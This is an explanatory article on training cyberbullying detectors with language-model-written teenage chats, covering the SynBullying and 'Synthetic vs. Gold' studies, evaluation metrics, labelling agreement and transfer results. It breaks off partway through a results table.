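# Training cyberbullying and hate speech detectors on messages written by language models, and how well they detect human abuse

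## Why train an abuse detector on messages written by a language model?

An abuse detector is a program that labels messages as harmful or harmless. Social media companies use them to find hate speech, and makers of child-protection software want them to catch bullying in children's chats. Developers build a detector by training a small language-processing model on thousands of labelled messages. Such messages are very hard to get for bullying among children, so researchers have had large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) write them instead.

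A language model, here called the generator, writes synthetic messages to train a classifier, called the detector. Messages that people write are called authentic. It remains unclear how well a detector trained on one kind of message works on another, which is known as transfer. A detector could do very well on synthetic bullying and still miss bullying written by a real thirteen-year-old.

### Cyberbullying, hate speech and toxicity

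The usual definition of cyberbullying comes from research on schoolyard bullying. The psychologist Dan Olweus defined bullying by three features: the bully means to do harm, does it repeatedly, and has more power than the victim. These features distinguish bullying from accidental hurt, single outbursts, and quarrels between equals. In 2008, Peter Smith and colleagues applied the same features to electronic contact.

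Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) explain in *Automatic detection of cyberbullying in social media text* that intent, a power imbalance and repetition are all hard to establish online. Text lacks tone of voice and facial expression, so readers can take a joke for an attack. Power may come from anonymity, technical skill or the victim's inability to escape. One humiliating post can do lasting harm once other people share it, even if the bully never posts again. Some of the pupils in *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying*, a qualitative study, also thought that a single act could count as cyberbullying. Van Hee and colleagues left repetition and power out of their working definition, which covers anything an individual publishes online that is aggressive or hurtful towards a victim.

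Many detectors read one message at a time, but a single message seldom shows who holds the power or how often the sender has done this before. Yi and Zubiaga (2022), in *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media*, argue that a detector should read the whole session, meaning all the comments between the people involved. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, the first of the Dublin City University studies of synthetic bullying, instead used a detector that labels each message in isolation. They also accepted synthetic messages that would amount to cyberbullying only if the sender repeated them and meant harm. This kind of "cyberbullying detector" therefore detects hurtful messages, and its makers test it on conversations where bullying is going on.

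International law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* offers a working definition, which is communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. One remark is enough, and the speaker need not have any power over the target. Toxicity is an even looser term. *How it Works*, the documentation for the comment-scoring service Perspective API, gives a common definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

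A racist insult that a classmate sends every evening falls under all three headings, but the headings don't always overlap. Van Hee and colleagues give "hi bitches, in for a movie?" as an example of a post that contains an insult but isn't bullying, and a class can bully someone without using offensive words by shutting them out of a WhatsApp group. Word lists are therefore a poor way to detect bullying. The profanity list that Van Hee and colleagues tried as a baseline caught about 80% of the English bullying posts but still scored worst overall, because it also flagged so much harmless swearing.

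### Why real conversations are scarce

Yi and Zubiaga found ten publicly accessible cyberbullying datasets. Six keep whole sessions together, four follow a rigorous definition, and only three do both: 4,813 items from Myspace, 2,218 from Instagram and 970 from the defunct video platform Vine. None of the three is newer than 2015. Teenagers' slang and emojis have changed since then, which Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) cite in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* as one reason for a lasting shortage of usable data.

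These datasets also come from platforms that researchers could crawl, but much of the bullying among children happens in closed groups. Among Irish 8- to 12-year-olds, 30% of those who took part in group chats had experienced cyberbullying, compared with 11% of those who did not, according to survey figures in the Cork Independent. (Group chats may not be the cause, since children who chat more may encounter more of everything, including bullying.) Public sites are easier to collect from, but stated ages there are unreliable, so a researcher cannot tell whether a post comes from a child. To collect private chats from known children, the researcher needs consent from their parents, who may lack the interest or the time. For a group chat, the researcher needs consent from many families, including the bully's.

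Annotators then have to read many messages to find a few abusive ones. Van Hee and colleagues crawled the question-and-answer site ASKfm without searching for keywords, to get a realistic mix, and their annotators found that 5,375 of 113,698 English posts, about one in 21, had to do with bullying. The yield was even lower on Twitter. Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020) report in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* that most annotators saw cyberbullying in only 0.7% of the tweets, even after a filter had narrowed the selection. The work is slow and expensive, and reading abuse for weeks can distress annotators.

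The Irish project behind the Dublin studies has faced most of these obstacles. The company Cilter, which DCU Anti-Bullying Centre now lists under its new name, Chirp, set out to build protection into the operating system of a child's phone. According to Kids Online Safety Research's *about this study*, the software is designed to check messages across apps, including encrypted ones such as WhatsApp, and notify a parent when it detects bullying, grooming or self-harm content. To train it, the developers needed examples of what children send each other in private. "Peer-to-peer messaging is very different from public posts on social media," James O'Higgins Norman, the centre's director, told TechCentral.ie in *Parental control platform to limit childrens’ exposure to harmful language* (2023). He added that no databases of harmful private language were publicly available.

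In October 2023, the project invited parents of children aged 6 to 16 to submit anonymised accounts of incidents and the language involved. The terms in Kids Online Safety Research's *submit your chats* ask parents not to involve the child, since recalling the incident might re-traumatise the child. A collection like this can supply real phrases but is unlikely to supply whole conversations, because parents will report the worst lines and leave out the ordinary chatter around them. A detector needs that chatter just as much to learn which messages not to flag.

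### Why the detector has to be small

A large language model that can write convincing bullying can presumably recognise it too. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, the best of the large models that Kazemi and colleagues tested labelled messages slightly more accurately than a small detector trained on human labels. They still ruled out using a large model to check messages on a child's phone, because the phone handles so many that checking each one this way would cost too much.

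Their detector is BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Llama 3.3, one of their generators, has 70 billion, more than 600 times as many. With synthetic training data, the developer pays to run the large model only once, to write the training messages, and afterwards the phone runs only the small one.

Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute in London, add that synthetic data can make sharing between teams easier, protect privacy better and reduce staff's exposure to harmful content. But they caution that it is not private by default, since a generator that imitates real records can leak them, and they note a growing concern that models get worse when they learn from synthetic data, even in part.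 Data with low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't closely match genuine data, can still be good enough for building a prototype, they point out, but a product that monitors children's messages has to meet a higher standard.

### How a detector is trained and tested

BERT has already learned general English from a large body of text. The developer adds a final layer that turns BERT's internal representation of a message into a probability that the message is harmful. Training then runs through the labelled messages in small batches and adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. This makes the correct labels more probable and penalizes confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. After training, the detector classifies a message as harmful if the probability of harm exceeds one half.

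Developers set aside part of their data for testing, because a detector's score on messages it has already seen is a poor measure of how well it handles new ones. The Dublin group uses a corpus of ten WhatsApp conversations, translated into English, in which Italian students role-played bullying cases. These messages count as authentic because people wrote them, even though the students were acting. *Synthetic vs. Gold* uses 1,314 of the 2,192 messages for training, 439 for validation (deciding when to stop training and which version to keep) and 439 for the final test. With so little data, the result depends noticeably on the random numbers that start each training run, so the group averaged at least 45 runs for each setting. *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025), a later study on the same corpus, held out one whole conversation at a time for testing and rotated through all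 ten.

Researchers can vary where the training messages come from, who labels them, and what the test consists of. The main set-ups are these:

| Set-up | Training messages | Training labels | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic-only | authentic | human | authentic |
| Synthetic-only | synthetic | language model | authentic |
| Augmentation | authentic and synthetic | human and language model | authentic |
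| Synthetic labels | authentic | language model | authentic |
| Reverse transfer | authentic | human | synthetic |
| Language model as detector | none | none | authentic |

Authentic-only training is the baseline for comparison, and a developer with plenty of authentic data would have little reason to use the other approaches. Synthetic-only training suits a developer with no authentic training data, who still needs a small authentic test set with human labels to check whether the detector works. Synthetic labels spare the annotators but don't address consent, because the messages still come from real people. Reverse transfer, in which a detector trained on authentic messages is tested on synthetic ones, is mainly a diagnostic. If the detector misses the harmful messages in a synthetic conversation, the generator is probably writing something different from what people write. But a language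 model also labelled those synthetic messages, so a low score may partly reflect its labelling.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a test set has 100 messages, 30 of them harmful, and a detector flags 40 messages, 20 of them correctly. It has caught 20 harmful messages, missed 10, raised 20 false alarms and correctly left 50 harmless messages unflagged.

Accuracy is the share of all messages with the correct label, here (20 + 50)/100 = 70%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, 20/40 = 50%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector caught, 20/30 = 67%. A parent who gets too many false alerts has a problem with precision; a child whose bullying goes unnoticed has a problem with recall. Harm-F1 combines the two by their harmonic mean:

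Harm-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall cannot make up for very poor precision, or the reverse. The same calculation for the harmless class gives a precision of 50/60, a recall of 50/70 and an F1 of 77%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 67%, and gives both classes equal weight even when one is rare.

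Now compare a rule that never looks at the text and calls every message harmless. It is right 70 times out of 100, exactly as often as the detector in the example, and it catches no bullying whatever. Its Harm-F1 is 0 and its macro-F1 41%. The opposite rule, which calls every message harmful, has perfect recall, and its precision equals the harmful share of the test set, *p*. Putting these into the formula gives

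Harm-F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*),

which for *p* = 0.3 is 0.6/1.3, or 46%. Flagging messages at random does worse: if the rule flags a fraction *f* of them, its precision is still about *p* but its recall is only about *f*, and the score falls to roughly 2*pf*/(*p* + *f*). With a coin toss that makes 37.5%. So 46% is about the best Harm-F1 that anyone can expect on such a test set without reading a word, and 70% is the corresponding figure for accuracy.

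These trivial baselines depend on the share of harmful messages. In the test set of *Synthetic vs. Gold*, 133 of the 439 messages are harmful, so calling everything harmless yields 69.7% accuracy and calling everything harmful yields a Harm-F1 of 46.5%. Kazemi and colleagues chose accuracy as their main measure because they considered the two classes reasonably balanced, and reported macro-F1 in an appendix. That choice seems generous to the detectors, since 70% accuracy sounds respectable but is barely better than calling everything harmless. Among the English ASKfm posts, of which 4.7% involve bullying, the same two baselines yield 95.3% accuracy and a Harm-F1 of 9%. A Harm-F1 of 50% would therefore be a real achievement on ASKfm, but on the role-play corpus it would barely beat flagging every message.

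## How are synthetic bullying conversations written and labelled?

The researchers in the Dublin studies took their test messages from the role-play corpus. They also based the synthetic conversations on it, giving language models the same stories that the Italian students had acted out.

### The role-play corpus

Rachele Sprugnoli and colleagues created the corpus in 2018 with students aged 12 and 13, and professional translators later put it into English. The students chatted in WhatsApp groups of about ten. One student played the victim and two played the bullies, while three or four supported the bullies and another three or four supported the victim. Each group started from one of four cases, which Kazemi and colleagues summarise in *Synthetic vs. Gold*:

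- Case A: a shy boy who loves ballet invites his class to watch him perform.
- Case B: a good pupil reports classmates for bringing cigarettes to school, and the school punishes them.
- Case C: a pupil's mother persuades the teachers to set more homework, and the class resents it.
- Case D: a video of a shy pupil dancing awkwardly goes round online.

The 2,192 messages are spread very unevenly across the cases. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, by Kazemi and colleagues, lists 1,077 messages in the four ballet conversations, nearly half the corpus, and only 130 in the two homework conversations. A detector that does well on the ballet case can therefore score well overall even if it does badly on homework.

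Experts labelled the messages by type of bullying (threat, insult, exclusion and so on), following guidelines that Van Hee's group had written for ASKfm. To train a detector, Kazemi and colleagues merged these types into a single harmful label. They also counted harmful messages from the victim, which earlier work with the English version had left out. This made 664 messages (30.3%) harmful, more than six times the share of bullying posts in the English ASKfm data. A high share is to be expected when about half the participants were assigned to bully someone or cheer the bullies on, and it is one of several reasons to be careful about treating acted conversations as real ones.

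### Building SynBullying

Kazemi and colleagues published SynBullying, a set of 120 conversations, in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok-2 each wrote 40 of the conversations.

The request to the generator describes one of the four cases and includes the problem behind it, such as "web virality" for the dancing video. It then lists eleven teenage characters: one victim, two bullies, four supporters of the victim and four supporters of the bullies. It ends with an instruction to write a realistic conversation of at least 100 numbered messages. Kazemi and colleagues started with a simple request and revised it several times after reading the models' output.

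The request gives the model the plot and the cast but no messages from the role-play corpus, so the model has to rely on its general training to imitate how teenagers write. A developer with no authentic messages would be in the same position, which makes this a relevant test. In the original exercise, about ten students typed at once in the WhatsApp groups, each with their own spelling, sense of humour and idea of where the argument should go, whereas in SynBullying one model writes all eleven parts.

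The resulting corpora look like this, with the number of conversations in brackets after the number of messages:

| Case | Role-play corpus | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ballet | 1,077 (4) | 1,542 (16) | 1,290 (16) | 1,600 (16) |
| B: cigarettes | 574 (2) | 922 (8) | 625 (8) | 760 (8) |
| C: homework | 130 (2) | 781 (8) | 695 (8) | 800 (8) |
| D: dancing video | 411 (2) | 1,525 (8) | 690 (8) | 800 (8) |
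| All | 2,192 (10) | 4,770 (40) | 3,300 (40) | 3,960 (40) |

Each generator wrote four times as many conversations as the students for every case, so each case makes up the same share of conversations in the synthetic and authentic data, but not the same share of messages. The students averaged 65 messages per conversation about homework and 287 about cigarettes, presumably because they found more to argue about in some stories. Grok-2 averaged exactly 100 in three of the four cases, which suggests that it mostly wrote the minimum the researchers had asked for. Llama averaged 83, which is below that minimum. Because of these differences in length, the homework case provides 6% of the authentic messages but between 16% and 21% of the synthetic ones.

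In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi and colleagues had avoided this imbalance by generating more messages than they needed and sampling from them so that each case had the same share as in the authentic training data. Their Llama pool contained 8,260 messages, including 972 written by an older version, Llama 3.

Reusing the four cases helps researchers narrow down why a detector trained on synthetic messages might do badly on the role-play corpus. Unfamiliar topics can't be the main reason, because the detector has already seen many arguments about the same topics, such as ballet and cigarettes. The cause is more likely to be how the generator writes or how the labeller labels. But for developers, reusing the cases makes the test somewhat too easy, because children's real quarrels won't be limited to four known stories.

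### Refusals and softened abuse

Companies train their models to decline requests for abusive content, and a request for conversations in which teenagers insult each other comes close to that. Kazemi and colleagues presented the task as research on cyberbullying detection. Models still refused occasionally, and the researchers repeated the request until they had enough conversations.

Repeating a refused request produces enough conversations, but it may also affect which ones end up in the corpus. If a model is more likely to refuse when a conversation is becoming vicious, the corpus will be milder than intended, and nobody can inspect the missing conversations.

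A model can also comply but write a tame conversation. GPT-4o's conversations contain 0.03 swear words per 100 words or symbols, compared with 0.78 in the students' conversations and 1.36 in Grok-2's. This softening is harder to deal with than a refusal because the output looks complete, with a victim, two bullies, a plot and the right number of messages, and sending the request again doesn't help. A developer who chooses a generator therefore also accepts its company's decision about how the model should handle abuse, which can change with the next version.

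### Other ways to make synthetic abuse

The Dublin method needs only a description of a case and its participants. Most of the other methods that Kazemi and colleagues review in *Synthetic vs. Gold* start from examples of real abuse.

One option is to show the generator a few authentic examples, called seeds, and have it write similar ones. Hui and colleagues did this in 2024 with a framework called ToxiCraft. A few dozen seeds are far easier to collect than thousands of training messages, and they give the generator some idea of the style. But the developer still has to collect them, and Kazemi and colleagues object that the approach does nothing specific to capture how young people communicate.

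A developer with more authentic data can fine-tune the generator, which means continuing its training on real messages until it imitates them. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz did this in 2024 with six datasets of toxic language, one of them German. For each dataset, they fine-tuned two copies of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, one on the toxic messages and one on the rest. They then generated new messages with each copy and filtered them for quality before training a detector on them. Nobody has to label these messages by hand, because each one is labelled according to the copy that produced it. Fine-tuning can probably also reduce the problem of softened abuse, since the model learns from real examples. In child protection, however, these real messages are hard to get.

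Ejaz and colleagues, also in 2024, took real aggressive and harmless messages from existing datasets and assigned them at random to invented users. They then decided which exchanges counted as cyberbullying by applying thresholds for repetition, intent to harm and whether the users were peers. This method includes the parts of the definition that most detectors leave out, and no generator has to imitate anyone's style. But randomly assigned messages don't respond to each other, so a detector can learn from them how often one user attacks another but not how a quarrel develops.

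Pérez and colleagues went furthest from text. They fitted a statistical model to survey answers from minors and used it to generate profiles of imaginary children, each with answers to 15 yes-or-no questions about cyberbullying. Such profiles may be useful for designing an educational game, which was their purpose, but they contain no messages and so can't train a detector that reads them. (Hate speech researchers have also had generators write in the voice of invented personas.)

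Of these methods, only the Dublin one produces text without starting from authentic messages. But it depends on what the generator learned about teenagers in training, and it requires a separate labelling step.

### From roles to labels

Every message in a SynBullying conversation is labelled with its sender's role, but the role doesn't determine whether the message is harmful. Bullies sometimes make small talk, and victims sometimes reply with insults. If the researchers had labelled every message from a bully as harmful, a detector trained on the data would have learned to flag bullies' greetings too.

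GPT-4o labelled all 12,030 messages, including those that Llama and Grok-2 had written. It received a whole conversation at a time, together with definitions of the types of bullying. It labelled each message harmful or harmless and gave each harmful message one or more types. Labelling with the whole conversation in view makes sense because whether a message is bullying can depend on what came before it, as with "Great dancing!", which is a compliment after a ballet show but mockery after a string of jokes about boys in tights.

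The earlier study, *Synthetic vs. Gold*, instead had language models label each message in isolation. Llama sometimes returned no label, and the researchers tried both treating those messages as harmless and leaving them out. Each generator seems to have labelled its own conversations, since Kazemi and colleagues remark that Llama's data proved useful despite Llama's weaker labels. When a detector trained on Grok-2's data does badly in that study, the cause could therefore be Grok-2's messages, its labels or both. SynBullying uses the same labeller for all three generators, so its comparison of them is less affected by differences in labelling.

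GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for labelling the messages. On the 439 authentic test messages in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, its labels matched the experts' 83.1% of the time, compared with 80.4% for Llama and 78.6% for Grok-2, with all three given the annotation guidelines. On the validation messages, GPT-4o scored 85.6% with or without the guidelines, while Grok-2 scored 75.9% without them and 81.3% with them.

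### How closely GPT-4o matches the experts

For SynBullying, Kazemi and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4o label all 2,192 messages of the role-play corpus and compared the result with the experts' labels:

| | GPT-4o: harmful | GPT-4o: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful | 548 | 116 | 664 |
| Experts: harmless | 249 | 1,279 | 1,528 |
| Total | 797 | 1,395 | 2,192 |

Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4o has a recall of 82.5% (548 of 664), a precision of 68.8% (548 of 797), a Harm-F1 of 75.0% and an accuracy of 83.3%.

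GPT-4o's accuracy is almost the same as in the earlier study, where it saw one message at a time, so there is no sign that reading the whole conversation brought its labels closer to the experts'. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4o and different selections of messages, which could hide a small gain but probably not a large one.

When most messages are harmless, two labellers will agree on most of them without even trying. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement one would expect by chance, *p*ₑ, if both labellers kept their own overall rate of harmful labels but handed them out at random:

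κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The experts label 30.3% of the messages harmful, and GPT-4o labels 36.4% harmful. At these rates, they would agree on about 55.4% of messages by chance (*p*ₑ), which is the sum of 0.303 × 0.364 for "harmful" and 0.697 × 0.636 for "harmless". They actually agree on 83.3%, which is about 28 percentage points above chance out of a possible 45, giving a kappa of 0.627. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, while a labeller that marked every message harmless would get 0 despite its 69.7% accuracy.

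A widely used scale from 1977 describes values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, but its boundaries are only a convention. The level of agreement between people is a more useful comparison. Kazemi and colleagues put it at 0.69 and conclude that GPT-4o comes close to human reliability.

The kappa of 0.69, however, comes from different messages. *Detection and Fine-Grained Classification of Cyberbullying Events* (Van Hee, Lefever and colleagues, 2015) reports it for two annotators who labelled about 6,500 Dutch posts from ASKfm. In a 2018 study by Van Hee and colleagues, more than two annotators labelled English posts, and kappa was 0.59. GPT-4o's result is higher than the English figure and lower than the Dutch one. Neither figure is an ideal comparison, because bullying is much rarer on ASKfm than in the role-play corpus, and kappa is sensitive to how common the harmful class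 is.

Two cyberbullying experts and a teenager relabelled the 130 translated messages of the homework case in the role-play corpus, and their kappas with the original labels ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Sarcasm caused much of the disagreement, for example when someone suggests to the annoyed class that they might discover they like studying. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.627 is within the human range, so it seems to agree with the original experts on whether a message is harmful about as well as another person would.

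### GPT-4o flags too much

Labels can have a respectable kappa and still err mostly in one direction. GPT-4o flagged 249 messages that the experts considered harmless and missed 116 that they considered harmful. Overall, it marked 797 messages as harmful, 20% more than the experts' 664.

Kazemi and colleagues regard this tendency to over-label harm as desirable in a safety application, where missing abuse is worse than raising a false alarm. That argument is stronger for a system that alerts a human moderator than for one that labels training data. A detector can average out some random labelling errors, but it will learn a consistent bias. On the role-play corpus, the experts would reject 31% of GPT-4o's harmful labels. If the same were true of the synthetic conversations, nearly a third of the "bullying" examples in the detector's training data would not be bullying, and parents would later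 get false alerts.

Part of the excess may come from people who fight back. The original ASKfm guidelines have a separate category for defending the victim, and Van Hee and colleagues' example begins by telling someone to shut up about the writer's sister. SynBullying drops this category because it assigns types only to harmful messages, so a labeller could easily mistake an angry defence for an attack. The corpus records who plays which role, so breaking down the 249 messages by sender would be a simple way to check, but no one has done this.

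The difference between the two labellers also matters for reading SynBullying's statistics. Its comparison of harm across corpora gives 36.4% for the authentic conversations, which is GPT-4o's figure (797 out of 2,192). The experts' figure is 30.3%. Using one labeller for all the corpora is the right way to compare them. GPT-4o labelled 34.5% of its own synthetic messages as harmful, slightly less than its figure for the students' conversations. Comparing that 34.5% with the experts' figure would be misleading, because the synthetic conversations would look more harmful than the students'.

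### Agreement by type of bullying

Agreement varies a great deal from one type of bullying to another. The table shows how well people agreed on ASKfm posts, as Van Hee and colleagues report, and how well GPT-4o reproduced the experts' labels on the role-play corpus:

| Type | Human kappa, English | Human kappa, Dutch | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.63 | 0.66 | 71% (relatives), 66% (body-shaming) |
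| Threat or blackmail | 0.65 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Curse or exclusion | 0.58 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Encouraging the bully | no cases | 0.21 | 48% |
| Defamation | 0.15 | 0.00 | 11% |

GPT-4o is best at labelling abuse that is clear from the words alone, such as insults about someone's mother or weight. It has more trouble with messages that encourage the bully, as do people. "I agree we should send her hate" is clear enough, but Van Hee and colleagues point out that with "hahaha" or "LOL", the annotator must decide what the writer is laughing at.

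Defamation, the spreading of confidential or damaging information about the victim to a large audience, is the hardest category for everyone to label. The two Dutch annotators agreed on it no better than chance. One of them often labelled it as an insult and sometimes did not consider it bullying at all. This is understandable because annotators, unlike classmates, have to rely on the text, which rarely shows whether a story is true, whether it was secret or how many people will read it.

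Kazemi and colleagues therefore argue that GPT-4o scores low on defamation because the task is difficult, not because the model is weak. They are probably right that no labeller could do well here, but that doesn't make the labels more useful. If people can't agree on which messages are defamatory, nobody can tell whether GPT-4o labelled them well. Some mislabelling doesn't matter for a detector that only separates harmful from harmless messages, since a rumour labelled as an insult still counts as harmful. But when GPT-4o labels a politely worded rumour as ordinary conversation, the detector learns to treat it as harmless.

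Kazemi and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o matches or beats human agreement on threats, on curses and exclusion, and on encouragement. The evidence for this is weaker because they use the Dutch figures, which are low for exactly these types. Kappa and F1 are nearly equal for a rare type (in the Dutch data, curses and exclusion have a kappa of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.20), so GPT-4o's kappa is probably about 0.6 for both threats and curses. That is far higher than the Dutch annotators' kappa for curses, but about the same as the English annotators' kappa for both types.

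The human agreement figure for encouragement is based on very few encouraging posts. Van Hee and colleagues found only 42 among 85,485 posts, or about one in 2,000. At that rate, the roughly 6,500 posts they used to measure agreement would contain about three, and a disagreement on just one of those would change the kappa considerably. In a group chat with four bully supporters, encouragement makes up much of the conversation, so the ASKfm figure is a poor guide to how well people could label it there.

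### Labels on the synthetic messages themselves

All these checks used messages that students wrote. Kazemi and colleagues later cited the comparison with human labels as confirmation that the synthetic labels are high quality, but that comparison didn't include any synthetic messages. GPT-4o's error rate on synthetic messages could be lower or higher.

There is some reason to expect fewer labelling errors in synthetic messages than in authentic ones. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, detectors trained on synthetic messages often labelled other synthetic messages with more than 90% accuracy, while detectors trained on authentic messages usually stayed below 83% on authentic ones. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data may be less varied or may express harm more clearly, and clearer messages should be easier to label correctly. But the high accuracy shows only that the labels follow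 a pattern that a small model can learn, and a labeller that made the same mistake every time would also produce such a pattern.

GPT-4o's labels are especially open to doubt when it also wrote the conversations. If it softens an insult so much that it no longer classifies it as one, the message enters the training data as harmless, even though it might still hurt a thirteen-year-old. Comparing GPT-4o's labels with experts' labels on the students' messages can't reveal this error, because GPT-4o didn't write those messages.

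Checking GPT-4o's labels directly would take little work. Experts could label 400 messages from each generator without seeing GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o agreed with them about as often as it does on the role-play corpus, that sample would be large enough to estimate the agreement rate for each generator to within about four percentage points either way. This would reveal whether the labels for one generator were much worse than for the others, which matters when comparing detectors trained on them.

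## Do detectors trained only on synthetic bullying recognise what teenagers write?

Detectors trained only on synthetic messages recognise some of the bullying teenagers write, but how much depends on which model wrote the training messages. The Dublin group has tested this twice on the role-play corpus. Detectors trained on Llama's conversations did better than a rule that ignores the text, but considerably worse than detectors trained on the students' own messages. Detectors trained on GPT-4o's or Grok-2's conversations were nearly useless.

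Kazemi and colleagues drew different conclusions from the two tests. *Synthetic vs. Gold* describes synthetic-only training as "close to" authentic-only training, while *SynBullying* says it "transfers poorly" to authentic conversations. The results differ much less than these descriptions suggest.

### Testing on 439 messages

For *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT on the authentic messages, and separately on messages from each of Llama, GPT-4o and Grok-2. Below, "the Llama detector" means BERT trained on Llama's messages, and likewise for the other two. The validation messages for these three detectors were also synthetic. Every detector labelled the same 439 test messages, and the scores are averages over at least 45 runs.

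The authentic set has 1,753 messages, counting training and validation together. The synthetic sets ranged from the same size to twice that. With the largest synthetic sets, the results were:

| Training messages | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 75.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 45.2% |
| Grok-2 | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| *None: call everything harmless* | 69.7% | 41.1% |
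| *None: flag 30% at random* | 57.8% | 50.0% |

The last two rows are trivial baselines. Flagging 30% of the messages at random gives an F1 of about 30% on the harmful class and 70% on the harmless one. Their average, 50%, is the highest macro-F1 anyone can expect on this test set without reading the messages.

Synthetic training delivers about half the accuracy gain of authentic training. The effective baseline on this test set is 69.7%, which the authentic detector exceeds by 11.8 percentage points and the Llama detector by 6.1. The Llama detector makes about 106 errors, compared with 81 for the authentic one. The claim that synthetic training comes close is based on the 5.7-point difference in accuracy between the two detectors, a comparison also given in the abstract that Kazemi and colleagues published at the RANLP conference in September 2025.

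The GPT-4o detector's accuracy of 70.4% is barely higher than that of a rule that labels every message harmless. The detector labels 309 of the 439 test messages correctly, and the rule would get 306 right. The detector must therefore flag about three more messages correctly than it flags wrongly. Given its macro-F1 of 45.2%, it flags only about 9 messages in total, of which about 6 are harmful. The test set contains 133 harmful messages, so the detector misses more than 95% of them.

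The Grok detector, by contrast, flags too many messages. The two scores imply that it flags more than half of all messages, including roughly 70% of the harmful ones and about half of the harmless ones. Its accuracy also varies widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 2.1 for Llama and 0.9 for GPT-4o. One run could easily reach 62% and the next only 46%.

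Kazemi and colleagues rank the generators by accuracy, which puts GPT-4o second and Grok-2 a distant last, but macro-F1 puts Grok-2 ahead of GPT-4o. Neither detector is usable, though the Grok-2 detector flags abuse more often than ordinary chat, whereas the GPT-4o detector flags almost nothing. "Close to authentic" therefore holds for only one of the three generators, and only when measured by accuracy. The three detectors' average accuracy is 66.8%, which is lower than the accuracy from giving every message the most common label.

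A developer with no authentic messages might not notice the problem, because the only available score would be the one on synthetic validation messages, which was often above 90%. How accurately a model labels messages also doesn't show how useful its own messages will be as training data. GPT-4o was the most accurate labeller of the three models, but the detector learned almost nothing from the messages it wrote.

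Averaging over many runs removes the effect of chance in training, but the results still depend on which messages ended up in the test set. With 439 test messages, an accuracy of around 76% has a margin of error of about four points either way. The synthetic-only detectors didn't train on the 439 authentic validation messages either, so these can serve as a second test. On them, the Llama detector scored 76.6%, the GPT-4o detector 70.1% and the Grok detector 52.3%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one selection of messages.

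### What more synthetic data buys

Synthetic messages are cheap, so a developer might hope to make up for their lower quality by generating more of them. Kazemi and colleagues varied the size of both kinds of training set, which makes it possible to compare them. The table gives accuracy on the test set:

| Training and validation messages | Authentic | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
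| 351 (20%) | 73.7% | – | – | – |
| 877 (50%) | 79.4% | – | – | – |
| 1,402 (80%) | 80.4% | – | – | – |
| 1,753 (100%) | 81.5% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| 2,104 (120%) | – | 74.5% | 70.3% | 52.9% |
| 2,805 (160%) | – | 75.3% | 70.3% | 53.5% |
| 3,506 (200%) | – | 75.8% | 70.4% | 54.2% |

The headline gap of 5.7 points thus comes from comparing training on 3,506 Llama messages with training on 1,753 authentic ones. When the two training sets are the same size, the gap is 8.1 points. The unequal comparison is still fair from the point of view of a developer, who can easily generate twice as many messages.

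Doubling the synthetic training data raised detectors' accuracy by 2.4 points with Llama's messages, 2.0 with Grok-2's and 0.2 with GPT-4o's. Llama's gains shrank as the set grew, with the first 351 extra messages adding 1.1 points and the last 701 adding half a point. At that rate, even a very large synthetic set would probably not match the authentic one. GPT-4o's gain was so small that there is little reason to generate more messages with it.

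The detector trained on 1,753 Llama messages scored 73.4%, about the same as one trained on 351 authentic messages. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that 3,506 Llama messages were as useful as around 500 authentic ones. So a developer who could obtain a few hundred labelled messages from real children would do about as well with those as with five to seven times as many from Llama.

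This comparison probably overstates the value of authentic messages somewhat. Each case contributed about a fifth of its messages to the test set, and the share of harmful messages is 30.3% in all three parts of the data, which suggests that the researchers divided the corpus message by message. If so, the detector trained on authentic messages learned from other messages in the same conversations it was tested on, with the same names, running jokes and insults. A developer's few hundred authentic messages would come from different children than those the detector is later used on, so they would probably help less.

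### Testing one conversation at a time

The test in *SynBullying* removes that advantage, because Kazemi and colleagues held out a whole conversation each time. Every case has at least two conversations, so the authentic detector had seen another group of students argue about the same story, but not the conversation itself. The synthetic-only detectors trained on the SynBullying conversations and also had to label the students' messages. The researchers repeated each experiment at least ten times and reported accuracy and Harm-F1:

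| Training messages | Harm-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 68.2% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 53.4% | 71.9% |
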